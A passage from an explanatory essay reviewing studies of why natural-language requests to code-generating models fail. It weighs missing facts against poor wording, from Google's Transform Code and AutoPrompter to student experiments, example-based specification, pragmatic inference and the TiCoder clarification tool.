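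4. **Test the better prompt.** They ran Transform Code on the improved version and compared the result with the wanted edit.

The two sources together gave 159 examples. Nam and colleagues used 111 to study what the requests left out and kept 48 to test a remedy. They then removed requests that asked only for documentation or simple renaming, because it was hard to say why the developer had disliked the result. For example, one developer asked for a description of a setting called frontCamera and got three lines, but wanted one. This left 72 examples for the study and 33 for the test.

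Of the 72 unsatisfactory edits, Transform Code got 43 right (59.72%) when it received the improved prompt, so the model could make those changes once the prompt described them well enough.

This doesn't mean that bad prompts cause 60% of failures. Gemini had seen the answer, so it may have included details that no developer would think to write. The developer may not even have known them, since some decisions in the code 30 minutes later may have been made after the failed edit. Some of the 43 might also have worked on a second attempt with the original wording, because retries can succeed by chance.

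The other 29 cases have several explanations. Some edits were hard to describe in a short prompt, such as adding dozens of imported files with no clear pattern. Sometimes the model couldn't make the change even with a good description. In a few cases, Transform Code produced something better than what the developer had written, but the researchers still counted it as a failure because they couldn't know whether the developer would have accepted it.

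### The five kinds of missing information

Three researchers read the prompts and Gemini's explanations and sorted the omissions into five kinds. Two of them then classified most of the examples separately and agreed well (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement). Each example could fall under up to two kinds, so the counts total more than 72.

| What was missing | Examples (of 72) | Original prompt | What the improved prompt added |
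|---|---|---|---|
| Specifics, such as a name, value or type | 28 | "fill result vector" | The type of the result |
| A plan for how to make the change | 28 | "replace with read -r-p" | An instruction to store the user's input directly in particular variables |
| The goal | 12 | "make it simpler" | An instruction to keep the original behaviour, and how to do so |
| Context from the wider codebase | 11 | "add [library]" | The library's location and the build rule that needed it |
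| The place or extent of the change | 6 | "surround values with #" | An instruction to wrap every function call in a certain group of variables |

(Nam and colleagues replaced some names with placeholders in brackets because the code is confidential.)

In most of these examples the developer's goal was clear enough, but the prompt lacked a detail about the result or the method. The developer could probably have supplied it if asked. Only 12 of the 72 left the goal unclear. Nam and colleagues consider those the hardest to repair, because the model can succeed only if the developer happens to want the most common kind of edit.

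Leaving the plan out of a request matters only if the developer cares how the change is made. Such a developer may reject a command that works as well as the one they prefer, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean the code is faulty.

Missing codebase context is largely a failure of common ground, the knowledge both sides share. The developer who wrote "add [library]" assumed that Transform Code had access to the library's location and the build rule that needed it, but it didn't. A colleague on the same team would probably have understood the request immediately.

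Nam and colleagues judged five of the original prompts satisfactory as written. Another published example, "Use ?:", also looks more like a mistake by the model than by the developer. The developer wanted to replace an if-else statement with "?:", a shorter standard way to choose between two values in a single expression. Transform Code instead inserted the characters "?:" into a comment more than a hundred lines further up.

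### "Simplify this"

One developer selected a short loop and typed "simplify this". The loop went through a list of existing hosts (machines on a network). It extracted each entry's name and address, and kept the entry only if the name was not among the new names and the address was not among the new addresses.

Transform Code returned a shorter loop that still extracted the address but no longer extracted the name. Instead, it checked whether the whole entry appeared in the list of new names.

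Suppose an entry reads "web1 10.0.0.5", and the new names include "web1" but the new addresses don't include 10.0.0.5. The original loop finds "web1" among the new names and drops the entry. The shorter loop looks for "web1 10.0.0.5", doesn't find it and keeps the entry. The code runs without errors, but the finished list contains a host it shouldn't.

The developer wanted the loop rewritten as a list comprehension, a compact way to build a list in Python, with both checks unchanged. Nam and colleagues conclude that the prompt lacked both a goal (shorter code) and a plan (the list comprehension). Their tool AutoPrompter rewrote the prompt as "Replace the loop with a more concise list comprehension for better readability." With that prompt, Transform Code produced an edit that behaved correctly.

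But the new prompt doesn't tell the model to preserve the loop's behaviour either, yet the second edit preserved it and the first didn't. Programmers normally assume that simplifying code leaves its results unchanged, so "simplify this" was arguably clear on the point that mattered most. Naming the list comprehension may have helped by steering the model towards a familiar pattern that it could apply reliably.

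This makes it harder to tell how much of the trouble comes from requests. A longer prompt fixed the problem, which suggests the original left something out. But a better model would have handled the original correctly, so the tool may also be at fault.

### Filling the gaps from the code

AutoPrompter tries to add missing details without asking the developer. It gives a language model the original prompt, the surrounding code, the rejected edit and the list of five kinds of omission. The model doesn't see the edit the developer wanted, which was available in the earlier analysis. It checks the prompt for each kind of omission and writes improved versions of up to 50 words each. If it can't confidently infer the missing information, it is supposed to ask for more context.

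In one published example, a developer typed "pass this in as an argument", and AutoPrompter added the names of the variable and the function from the code. Another developer asked for default values for every member of a class. AutoPrompter followed common convention and added that numbers should start at 0 and lists should start empty.

Nam and colleagues tested AutoPrompter on the 33 requests they had set aside, and compared three ways of choosing among its suggestions.

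| Method | Wanted edit produced |
|---|---|
| AutoPrompter chose the prompt that seemed best | 16.7% |
| A language model chose the best of the resulting edits | 25.9% |
| The tool chose the edit least like the rejected one | 27.2% |
| Upper limit, with the wanted edit shown to AutoPrompter | 36.7% |

The most successful method repaired 9 of the 33 edits (about 27%). It was based on the idea that a developer who has rejected an edit probably wants something quite different.

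The "27% improvement" was measured only on these known failures. The original prompts score zero because the researchers selected requests that had failed, so the figure doesn't mean that Transform Code became 27% more accurate overall. With only 33 examples, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 44%. The figure is also the best result from three methods tested on the same examples. The test doesn't separate the benefit of better wording from that of trying again. A fairer comparison would have run the original prompt several times and picked the edit least like the rejected one.

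The upper limit is also much lower than the 59.72% from the earlier analysis, although in both cases a language model saw the answer while improving the prompt. Some of the difference may be chance, because there are so few examples. The two results suggest that a better prompt could repair only about half of the failures.

Even so, AutoPrompter achieved about three-quarters of what was possible when the answer was known (27.2 ÷ 36.7). This suggests that much of the information developers left out could be recovered without asking them. AutoPrompter's only new evidence about the particular request was that the developer had rejected an edit, so most of the information was probably available to Transform Code from the start, but the original model failed to draw the right conclusions from it.

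Google also improved Transform Code without changing the prompts. Tabachnyk and colleagues found that the model had trouble following instructions, made unrelated edits and deleted unfinished code. They attributed this to its training on finished, reviewed code, whereas developers use the tool on code they are still writing. When they trained it further on 400 edits that developers had written after rejecting a suggestion, the acceptance rate rose from 55% to 63%. These corrections taught the model better defaults, so the same short prompts more often produced what developers wanted.

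### From local edits to agents

The study covers one company, one month and a model from early 2025. Google's developers work on many kinds of software, but they share internal libraries and conventions that a model can learn. The detailed analysis also left out very long edits because they were too hard to check by hand, so it provides little evidence about large changes.

Transform Code is much simpler than a coding agent because it only suggests edits to a small section of code. An agent could probably find the library's location and the right build rule by itself, so missing codebase context should cause fewer failures. Inferring unstated requirements from a whole project is harder, though. Tests might also have caught the change in behaviour after "simplify this", if any covered that loop.

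Agents also receive larger tasks, which leave more choices open. A developer using Transform Code sees a wrong guess within seconds, as a few highlighted lines, and can discard it with one click. An agent may build on a wrong guess across many files before the developer sees any of it, and trying again could take many minutes. Spending half a minute on a better prompt therefore makes more sense with an agent.

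## Whether wording or missing facts make a description fail

A rewritten request can succeed because it adds a fact that the original lacked, or because it states the same facts in words that the model interprets more reliably. The Google study couldn't separate these explanations, because Gemini could change both the content and the phrasing of a failed prompt.

Better models may eventually cope with poor wording, but even a perfect model would have to guess at missing facts, as would a human colleague.

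### A human expert in place of the model

One way to tell whether a request fails because of its wording or because it lacks facts is to give it to a competent person. Xu, Vasilescu and Neubig (2021), in *In-IDE Code Generation from Natural Language*, did this with queries from an experiment that predates today's coding agents. They built a plug-in for PyCharm, a Python editor, and had 31 programmers use it on small tasks such as handling files and plotting data. When a participant typed a query, the plug-in offered several code snippets, some written by a model and the rest taken from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers.

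One of the researchers, who had eight years of Python experience, then tried to write the code for 50 randomly chosen queries. The researcher started with only the query and, if that wasn't enough, also looked at the file the participant had been editing.

| What the expert needed | Queries | Participant had chosen the model's code | Participant had chosen a Stack Overflow snippet |
|---|---|---|---|
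| The query alone | 20 (40%) | 12 | 8 |
| The query and the open file | 14 (28%) | 6 | 8 |
| More than the query and the file | 16 (32%) | 1 | 15 |

No model could have answered the last 16 queries reliably, because the missing facts were in neither the query nor the file. Queries that were insufficient on their own were often just a few keywords, such as "csv writer", perhaps because participants were used to search engines. Writing in keywords is partly a matter of style, but it also makes people leave out facts such as which data to write and where.

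Two of the queries, "pandas output csv" and "pandas to csv", are almost identical. Both ask for code that saves a table of data to a file. The expert could answer "pandas output csv" after looking at the participant's code, but not "pandas to csv", because the participant who wrote it hadn't yet created a table to save.

Xu and colleagues treat the share of sufficient queries as an upper bound on what a perfect model could achieve. The bound isn't strict, because participants chose the model's code for seven of the 30 queries that the expert couldn't answer from the text alone, including "pandas to csv". A programmer can accept a snippet with the wrong variable name and correct it in seconds, so a reasonable guess is useful even when some facts are missing.

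The sample also leaves out the least successful queries, because the plug-in recorded a query only if the participant selected one of the results. The true share of insufficient queries may therefore be higher. With 50 queries, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points. The judgments also depend largely on one person.

The model also caused some of the failures. In eight cases the query was complete, but the participant still preferred a Stack Overflow snippet. Most of these were simple requests such as "get time and date", which current models handle easily. Coding agents can also read the project's files, so the 14 queries that needed the open file should no longer cause much trouble. For the other 16, an agent would still have to guess or ask a question.

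### Beginners describing a function in words

The expert had to judge what each participant wanted. In *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, Nguyen, Babe and colleagues (2024) avoided this by setting the goal themselves. In 2023 they recruited 120 students at three US institutions who had completed an introductory programming course but no later ones. Each student attempted eight of 48 problems, all at about the level of that course.

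For each problem, the student saw the name of a function, the names of its inputs and a few sample inputs with the correct results. If the researchers had explained the problem in words, the student could have copied the explanation. The student then described the function in English, and OpenAI's code-davinci-002, a leading code model at the time, wrote the function from the names and the description, without seeing the examples. The website tested the code on the examples and showed the student which ones failed. The student could then edit the description or move on.

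Students eventually solved 57% of their problems, but only 24% of individual attempts succeeded. One student solved a problem on the 32nd attempt, and another gave up after 26. Students who got a problem at the end of the session did no better on it than students who got it at the start, so about an hour of practice didn't noticeably help.

Forty-eight students said they added detail after a failure, and 21 said they added programming terms. When a problem took more than one attempt to solve, the final description averaged about nine words longer than the first. Like some of Google's developers, students sometimes resubmitted the same description, which worked in only eight of 107 cases.

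Many students misunderstood what the model needed. The most common theory, held by 46 of them, was that it searched the description for keywords. Of these students, 16 thought it looked the keywords up in something like a dictionary or database. Only 19 students compared the model to ChatGPT or a similar system. A student who believes in keyword lookup will naturally respond to a failure by searching for a better word, even if the description is missing a fact.

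Nguyen and colleagues thought these students were wrong about the mechanism but right that it helps to sound like a programmer. Their data on the students' backgrounds doesn't settle the question. Descriptions by students who had programmed outside the course had an estimated 24% chance of producing working code, compared with 17% for the others, but experience teaches both the vocabulary and which details code depends on. Students raised in households without English did about as well as the rest. This counts against language as the main obstacle, but only slightly, because all of them had been admitted to selective universities that teach in English.

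### Swapping words and counting facts

Several of the same researchers later tested the two explanations separately. *Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used 1,749 descriptions that 80 students had written in the experiment.

To test wording, they marked every reference to 12 common programming concepts in each student's first and last descriptions of a problem. They then replaced the terms for one concept at a time with other terms students used, and left everything else unchanged. For example, "convert the input into integers" became "convert the input into whole numbers". They made 65 kinds of substitution, had three newer models write 200 programs for each description before and after the change, and compared how often the programs passed the tests.

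Replacing students' unconventional terms with standard ones did not reliably improve results, but some changes in the other direction did harm. All three models did worse when "set" replaced "list", or when "print" or "display" replaced "return". These swaps change the meaning as well as the style, so a model that follows the new word is doing what the description says. In Python, a set is a different kind of collection from a list, and a function that prints a result shows it on the screen without passing it back to the rest of the program.

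To test for missing facts, experienced programming teachers listed the "clues" for each of 33 problems, meaning the pieces of information about what the function should do. They then recorded which clues each description contained and how students changed the clues between attempts.

One problem asks for a function that calculates a grocery bill. It has eight clues, including multiplying each price by the quantity, applying the sales tax and rounding to two decimal places. In the first example, the groceries cost 14.43 before a 7% tax, which makes 15.4401, but the correct answer is 15.44. One student described everything except the rounding, and the code failed. The code passed once the student added that a number with more than two decimal places should be shortened to two, even though a programmer would have written "round" instead of "shorten".

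Another student never mentioned rounding. Their second attempt changed "tax" to "taxes", the third gave more detail about the list's structure, which was already clear, and the fourth added the multiplication. The student then gave up, one clue short of a description that worked for many others.

The same pattern appears across the problems. The table shows how often students' final descriptions produced working code.

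| Model | All clues present | At least one clue missing |
|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002, during the experiment | 90% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 46% |

The figures for code-davinci-002 are somewhat inflated because students stopped as soon as that model produced working code, sometimes by luck. The other three models received the finished descriptions later, so comparing them with each other is fairer. GPT-4o did much better than the small Llama model on incomplete descriptions, presumably because it guessed the missing facts more often. But it also did much better on complete ones, so completeness helped both models by about the same amount (40 points compared with 36).

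Students who kept getting the same wrong results had usually left a clue out of their descriptions. Students whose attempts returned to an earlier failure eventually solved the problem 30% of the time, compared with 72% otherwise. About 90% of the edits in these loops were to descriptions with missing clues, and two-thirds of the edits only reworded or adjusted clues already there. *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (Zi, Li and colleagues, 2025) suggests that students also get stuck because beginners have trouble understanding the code a model returns. They may see that the code fails without knowing which fact to add to the description.

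The evidence about wording is stronger than the evidence about facts, because the researchers changed the wording experimentally but only observed which clues were missing. Students who omit clues may also write worse descriptions in other ways. The teachers chose the clues partly by looking at what successful descriptions contained, which makes the link between missing clues and failure somewhat circular. The word swaps tested only technical terms, so they don't show whether a clearer order or better sentences would have helped.

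Facts and wording also overlap. Of the edits that led directly to working code, 43% added no new clue, but most of these gave more detail about an existing one. Changing "the prices in the lists" to "the last two items in each list" could count as adding a fact or as improving the wording, depending on how finely one divides the clues.

Occasionally, a description that contained every clue failed because of its wording. One student wrote that if a key in a dictionary (a table of names and values) is a planet, the function should add its mass to the total. The dictionary was named "planets", so the model wrote code that checked whether each key was in the dictionary. Every key was, so the code would have added the mass of everything listed there, including anything that wasn't a planet. Dijkstra warned about this kind of ambiguity, but Lucchetti and colleagues found only a handful of such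 cases.

### Teaching people to state requirements

If missing facts are the main problem, people should get better results when they learn to include those facts. *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a randomised experiment with 30 people who had little experience of writing complex prompts. Participants saw a working game, such as a customised noughts and crosses, and sample conversations with a chatbot, such as a travel adviser. They had to write prompts that would make a model reproduce the game and the chatbot.

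Each participant took a test, trained for 40 minutes, and then took a second test. Half watched a video on standard prompting advice, such as giving the model a role and specifying a format, and then practised with ChatGPT. The other half practised only describing what a program should do. When they left out a requirement, a tutoring chatbot gave a hint, such as asking what appeared above the board in Tetris. When a requirement was vague, the system could show them a game based on a deliberate misreading of it. A participant who wrote only that keys should move the pieces might see pieces that moved upwards.

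The researchers scored each prompt by averaging the percentage of requirements it stated correctly and the percentage of intended features that worked in GPT-4o's output. The group that practised stating requirements improved by 19 points, from 21.9% to 40.9%, which is a little over one standard deviation. The group with ordinary prompt training improved by 0.7 points.

Half of that score measures the skill the training taught, so the effect on the output is more informative. It was smaller but still substantial, at 12.7 points. Extra effort may explain some of that effect, because the requirements group spent longer on the final test (19 minutes versus 14) and wrote longer prompts (796 characters versus 458).

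The training mainly reduced omissions, which fell from 5.6 to 3.2 per participant. Inaccurate requirements rose slightly, from 0.5 to 0.7. Across all the prompts, those with more omissions tended to produce worse output (a correlation of −0.49), while inaccuracies were almost uncorrelated with output quality (0.05). Ma and colleagues infer that models can correct a mistaken requirement more easily than they can supply a missing one. That is plausible, but participants made so few inaccurate statements that the study could hardly have detected their effect.

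The researchers also tried fixing the prompts automatically with Prompt Maker, a popular tool that restructures a prompt, improves its fluency and adds standard phrases. With its help, the group with ordinary training gained 7.3 points, well short of 19.1. Some of that gain may have come from added facts, because the tool sometimes filled in a common requirement that the prompt lacked, such as a message for a tied game. But 51 prompts failed to mention crossing out the winning cells, and the tool added that requirement to none of them.

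Rewriting could also make things worse. When two participants described their game as "interactive", Prompt Maker rewrote their prompts to specify a web application, which was harder to build, and the resulting code worked poorly.

The requirements training kept its advantage with a stronger model. When the researchers gave the same prompts to o3-mini, a newer model that reasons before answering, the requirements group gained about 23 points and the other group gained 2. The newer model followed stated requirements more faithfully, so stating them helped more.

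The tasks probably exaggerate the benefit for everyday requests. The researchers wanted features that a model wouldn't produce by default, and the games came from a university course whose teachers had added unusual requirements to stop students from cheating with language models. An ordinary version of noughts and crosses would need a much shorter description.

People still left out a lot after training. The requirements group scored 41% on average, and the best score was 63%. Participants could inspect the finished game or sample conversations while they wrote, so when they missed a requirement, they either failed to notice a feature or didn't realise they needed to mention it.

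### Instructions for people

People left things out of their instructions long before they wrote them for language models. In *Natural language programming*, Miller (1981) asked 14 students with no computing experience to imagine they were clerks in a personnel office. The students wrote instructions a new colleague could follow to answer six requests, such as listing the employees over 50 who earned more than eight dollars an hour. The information was in three paper-style files, two sorted by name and one by employee number.

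Miller asked for detail and required at least five steps per request, but the students commented that the problems were straightforward and needed little explanation. Across all 14 students, the instructions for each of the two simplest requests omitted only one necessary action. The instructions for the most complex request, which combined two alternative conditions and all three files, had 54 omissions. Students often forgot to say how to get from one file to another, which required looking up the employee's number first.

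Students also left gaps in their instructions for simple tasks. One task asked for a list of what each employee should be paid for the last period, and the instructions for it had 17 omissions. In most cases, students didn't say to find a figure such as the hourly wage, or to multiply the wage by the hours worked. Miller suspected that they thought of calculating pay as a single action and didn't see any steps to explain.

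*Studying the Language and Structure in Non-Programmers' Solutions to Programming Problems* (Pane, Ratanamahatana and Myers, 2001) found a similar lack of procedural detail when children were shown scenes from Pac-Man and asked how the game should work. The children tended to write rules about events and to treat a group of objects as a whole, without saying how to go through its members one at a time. In the four requests that involved searching the files, Miller's students also dealt with whole groups of employees in over 90% of the steps that created a new list.

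Miller considered two explanations for the omissions, similar to the two in this section. The students may have had a full solution in mind but expressed it badly, or they may never have worked one out. He couldn't tell from his data which was right, though he noted that other observations of novice programmers favoured the second. He also named style, semantics and knowledge of the world as the three main obstacles to natural-language programming.

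Current models have largely overcome the obstacles that the descriptions by Miller's students would have posed. A coding agent knows that pay is hours times wage, can work through a list without being told how, and can inspect the files to see how they connect. But neither the agent nor Miller's new clerk could infer that this particular game should cross out the winning cells.

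## Whether a few examples are enough to convey intent

The students in the study by Nguyen and colleagues learned what each function should do from a few input-output examples, each pairing a sample input with the result the program should give. Many then had trouble describing the function in words. Giving the model the examples themselves would avoid this step. Examples contain no ambiguous words, and anyone can check the finished code against them. But a few examples cover only a few cases, and a developer can't easily tell whether the agent will handle the others as intended.

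### When examples suffice

An example pairs an input with its correct result, and a program is consistent with a set of examples if it produces the correct result for every input in the set. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) points out that infinitely many programs are consistent with any finite set of examples.

An agent would never write most of the programs that fit the examples, so the developer needs to rule out only the plausible ones that are wrong. The examples suffice if every fitting program the agent might plausibly write gives the results the developer wants on the inputs that matter.

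Suppose a developer asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list of numbers, and the agent might write any of these four.

| Program | Result for 1, 2, 3 | Result for 1, 2, 3, 2 | Result for 3, 1, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first copy | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 1 |
| Keep the last copy | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Keep one copy and sort the list | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Drop every number that repeats | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3 | 1 |

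The input 1, 2, 3 doesn't distinguish the four programs, because they all return it unchanged. The input 1, 2, 3, 2 distinguishes the programs that keep one copy of the 2 from the program that drops both. If the developer gives 1, 2, 3 as the expected output, the example also rules out the program that keeps the last copy. It doesn't rule out the program that sorts its output, because 1, 2, 3 is already in ascending order. The example 3, 1, 3 → 3, 1 leaves only the program that keeps the first copy.

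The developer only has to rule out programs that give the wrong output on inputs that matter. If every list is already in ascending order, the first three programs always give the same output, so the example 1, 2, 2 → 1, 2 is enough.

A developer would think of the example 3, 1, 3 only after realising that the agent might sort the list. A developer with only one reading in mind will find that every example fits it, so the examples will look sufficient even when they aren't. The developer doesn't see the other programs the agent might have written, and may not know which inputs will turn up once people use the program.

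Adding examples at random is a slow remedy. Chan and Cotterell give a guarantee for examples that are a random sample of the inputs that matter. Let π be the probability that the model assigned to a program beforehand, N the number of examples, and δ the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. If the program fits all N examples, it is wrong on at most this share of inputs:

(ln(1/π) + ln(1/δ)) / N

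For a program with a prior probability of one in a thousand, and a 5% risk that the guarantee fails, 100 examples guarantee an error rate below about 10%, while ten guarantee only a rate below 99%. Most programs will do much better than this worst case, but random examples easily miss rare inputs. If 1% of inputs are unusual in some way, ten random examples will include none of them about 90% of the time.

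### What the choice of example reveals

Developers don't usually pick examples at random. A reader who assumes that the developer chose them to be informative can rule out some interpretations that fit the examples. For instance, 1, 2, 3, 2 → 1, 2, 3 could mean "remove duplicates and sort," but a developer who wanted a sorted list would probably have started with numbers that were more clearly out of order, such as 3, 1, 2, 1.

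In *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication*, Pu, Ellis and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a calculation. They began with a literal reader, who considers every program consistent with the examples equally likely. They then modelled a speaker, who favours the examples most likely to lead the literal reader to the right program. A pragmatic reader works out which program would have led that speaker to choose the examples given.

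In a small game, a speaker thinks of an unbroken line of filled cells in a row of four, then reveals that the second and third cells are filled. Four lines fit: the two middle cells alone, the first three cells, the last three, or all four. A literal reader gives each a 25% chance. A pragmatic reader gives the two middle cells 31% and the full row 19%, because a speaker with a longer line in mind could have revealed other cells instead.

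Pu and colleagues asked 48 people to place symbols one at a time on a seven-by-seven grid until a program reproduced a target pattern, one of 17,976 possibilities. Participants needed 2.8 fewer symbols on average with the pragmatic version of the program than with the literal one, and 77% found the pragmatic version easier. With the literal version, they had to mark empty cells to show where a pattern ended, while the pragmatic version could infer the pattern's size from its corners.

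Vaduguru, Fried and Pu (2023), in *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers*, extended the approach to regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. They trained one model on informative examples and another on random ones, then had 11 people use both. Training on informative examples raised accuracy by 22.8 percentage points, from roughly 44% to 67%.

Inferring intent from a developer's choice of examples can mislead when the developer didn't choose them with care. If someone pastes in the first three rows of a file, the absence of negative numbers means nothing, but a reader who assumes the rows were chosen deliberately may conclude that the program needn't handle negative numbers.

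### Programs from examples alone

Fu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The First Prompt Counts the Most!*, tested how well six language models, the strongest of which was GPT-4o mini, could work out a function from examples. They used 172 small programming tasks and gave every function the same meaningless name, so the models could not infer what it did from its name.

Each model first received a few randomly chosen examples. If its code matched them, the researchers searched for inputs on which the code and a hidden reference program gave different results. They added some of these inputs, with the correct results, to the conversation and asked the model to revise its code. This continued for up to five rounds, or until they found no more differences. The attempt failed if the code ever contradicted an example the model had already received.

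One task shows why the first examples often weren't enough. The function should check whether the third of three numbers is the sum of the other two. The first examples give "true" for 1, 2, 3 and "false" for both 10, 5, 2 and 5, 2, 3. These examples also fit a function that checks whether the numbers are increasing, and one that checks whether the first number is 1.

The table shows how often three of the models implemented the intended function in at least one of five attempts. The keywords were only a rough hint, such as "Arithmetic Operation" for a function that adds 17 to a number.

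| Model | Examples only | Examples and keywords | Examples and full description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26% | 45% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 18% | 37% | 83% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 8% | 20% | 57% |

Later examples added little. About 90% of GPT-4o mini's successes came in the first two rounds. For most of the other models, examples after the first round produced no more than ten new successes in 860 runs. Fu and colleagues recommend putting the most representative examples in the first prompt and starting a new conversation if several corrections haven't worked.

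Some of the code was consistent with the examples without capturing any rule. For the function that adds 17, the examples were 17 → 34, 35 → 52 and −21 → −4. Llama 2 wrote a program that hard-coded the answers for those three inputs and returned 0 for everything else. CodeLlama produced a formula, but it fitted none of the examples.

These were small models, and stronger ones soon did better. *CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh et al., 2025) gave 18 models ten examples of each of 1,114 hidden Python functions. The models could request outputs for more inputs, up to 30 examples in total, and could check their code against the hidden function twice. The best model, o3-mini, succeeded on 52.7% of the functions, and on 59.5% when it could also see the function's name, such as "is_palindrome". The name helped all 18 models, even though it was only a few words long and they already had at least ten examples.

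Examples also help when the model has a description. *DatalogBench* (2026) tested six recent models on turning plain-language requests into Datalog, a database query language. Adding one example raised the average success rate by about six percentage points. Claude Opus 5 had the highest rate, 75.7% with one example. Traditional tools that learn from examples alone reached at most 36.0%.

The benefit of examples after the first varies. In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues added tests to the descriptions in two sets of programming exercises and gave them to an early version of GPT-4. On MBPP, a set for beginners, its success rate rose from 67% with no tests to 78% with one and 81% with all of them. On HumanEval, it rose from 61% to 65% and then 70%. The researchers marked the code with the same tests, so even with all of them in the prompt,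 GPT-4 often failed tests it had been given, and missing information can't explain all of those failures.

A description seems better for conveying a general rule, and an example for settling a particular case that the description leaves open. Even a vague description helps the model look for the right rule, which is hard to infer from a handful of results.

### Prompts that failed ten times

*Guidelines to Prompt Large Language Models for Code Generation* (Midolo, Tufano and colleagues, 2026) studied how to repair a prompt that consistently fails. Four models each attempted 1,678 Python exercises ten times. In 2,369 cases, all ten of a model's programs for an exercise failed the tests.

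The researchers then showed the model the test errors and let it revise its code up to five times. This produced working code in 986 cases. For each of these, the model received the failed programs, the errors and the working code, and rewrote the original prompt to include what had been missing. The researchers ran the new prompt on its own ten times and counted it as repaired if at least one program passed. That happened in 690 cases, or 29% of the original failures.

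One exercise was to write a function that converts a decimal number to binary, "represented as a string with no leading zeros". The original prompt didn't mention negative numbers, but the tests included them. GPT-4o mini's revised prompt included instructions to put a minus sign in front of the result for a negative number and to return "0" for zero.

An example could have supplied the missing fact, but only the right one. For the number 5, Python's built-in conversion gives "0b101", and a common shortcut removes the first two characters to leave "101". For −5, the built-in result is "-0b101", so the same shortcut leaves "b101". A developer who added the example 5 → 101 would not have exposed the problem, whereas −5 → −101 would have. (The exercise's author may never have thought about negative numbers either. In a benchmark, the reference solution determines the right answer even in cases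 that nobody considered.)

Midolo and colleagues compared the old and new versions of 627 repaired prompts and derived ten guidelines from the changes. Many prompts changed in more than one way.

| Change to the prompt | Share of repaired prompts |
|---|---|
| Explained details of the algorithm | 57% |
| Specified the format of inputs and outputs | 44% |
| Added examples | 24% |
| Stated what must be true of the result | 23% |
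| Said which software libraries to use and why | 19% |
| Specified errors and error messages | 12% |
| Used firmer language, such as "must" for "should" | 9% |
| Stated what must be true of the input | 7% |
| Used the same term for the same variable | 3% |
| Replaced "otherwise" with an explicit condition | 1% |

The common changes mostly add facts, and changes to wording alone are rare. Lucchetti and colleagues also found that missing facts matter more than terminology. However, Midolo and colleagues didn't test the changes separately, so a frequent change isn't necessarily an effective one. The models were also given the list of failed tests and a working solution, which a developer writing a prompt normally doesn't have. The researchers excluded prompts that contained the finished code or details that a developer could have learned only from the tests.

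Midolo and colleagues also surveyed 50 practitioners from their professional network. Only 48% said they supplied examples in at least a quarter of their prompts, and 8% did so in more than three-quarters. Yet respondents rated examples as one of the more useful additions. The researchers think developers may be unaware of the benefit, though that is hard to reconcile with the high ratings. Effort is another possible reason. An ordinary example can seem too obvious to include, and an unusual one requires the developer to think of the case and work out the correct result.

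### Letting the model propose the examples

A model can do some of that work. Fakhoury and colleagues built TiCoder, which looks for inputs on which plausible programs give different outputs and prompts the user about those inputs.

1. The user describes a function in ordinary language.
2. A language model writes a number of candidate programs and a number of tests, each consisting of an input and a proposed result.
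3. TiCoder runs every program on every test and records which ones pass.
4. It shows the user the test that divides the programs most evenly.
5. The user accepts the test, rejects it or says that the program needn't handle that input. In another version, the user can also supply the correct result.
6. TiCoder discards the programs that contradict the answer, then either asks about another test or shows the remaining programs.

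TiCoder measures how evenly a test splits the candidate programs by dividing the smaller group by the larger. Suppose the candidates are the four programs for removing duplicates. The test 1, 2, 3 → 1, 2, 3 scores 0, because every program passes. The test 3, 1, 3 → 3, 1 scores 1/3, because one program passes and three fail. The test 1, 2, 3, 2 → 1, 2, 3 scores 1, because two pass and two fail, so TiCoder asks the user about it first. Two programs remain whichever answer the user gives, and one more question can separate them.

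A user conveys more information by supplying the correct result than by accepting or rejecting a proposed one. The four programs give three different results for the input 1, 2, 3, 2. If the programs are equally likely to be the intended one, the correct result conveys 1.5 bits on average, compared with 1 bit for a yes or no. But supplying the result takes more work and is easier to get wrong.

Fakhoury and colleagues tested both versions with 15 programmers, nine of them from universities. Each participant did three tasks, with a different assistant for each. The baseline assistant showed five programs, one correct and four with bugs, and the participant had to find the correct one. The other two assistants first asked the participant about two tests and removed the programs that contradicted the answers.

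| | No tests | Accept or reject tests | Supply the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of tasks done correctly | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time in seconds | 328 | 284 | 254 |
| Mental effort and stress (0 to 100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |

The improvement from 40% to 84% is statistically significant, but the improvement to 64% is not. Both versions of TiCoder significantly reduced the reported effort and stress, but the differences in time could be due to chance.

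One task shows how supplying results can go wrong. The function had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. All participants who saw the test 1, 2, 4, 6 → 0 accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the result themselves answered 3, presumably because they looked for a gap in the list and forgot about 0. That answer led TiCoder to discard every program that correctly returned 0. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have accepted 3 if the model had proposed it. They consider it essential to let users skip a test they aren't sure about.

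The experiment's design favoured TiCoder in some ways. The researchers chose tests that would eliminate at least one faulty program, and there was always a correct program to find. They also told participants what the function should do, so the study measures how well people recognise code that meets a given requirement. Developers with a half-formed idea of what they want may find the tests harder to judge.

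To test TiCoder on more tasks, the researchers let a reference program answer in place of a user. With GPT-4 on MBPP, the success rate rose from 67% to 82% after one accept-or-reject question and to 84% after five. One question did about as well as putting all the exercise's tests in the prompt. These figures are an upper limit because the reference program never answers wrongly.

Choosing the inputs can greatly reduce the number of answers needed. In the earlier calculation, a program with a prior probability of one in a thousand needed 100 random examples to bring the error rate below about 10%. Chan and Cotterell's method still runs the candidate programs on 100 random inputs, but it asks the user for the expected output only where the candidates' disagreement helps rule some of them out. It needs at most nine answers if each one eliminates at least half of the remaining probability and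 no wrong program starts out more likely than the right one.

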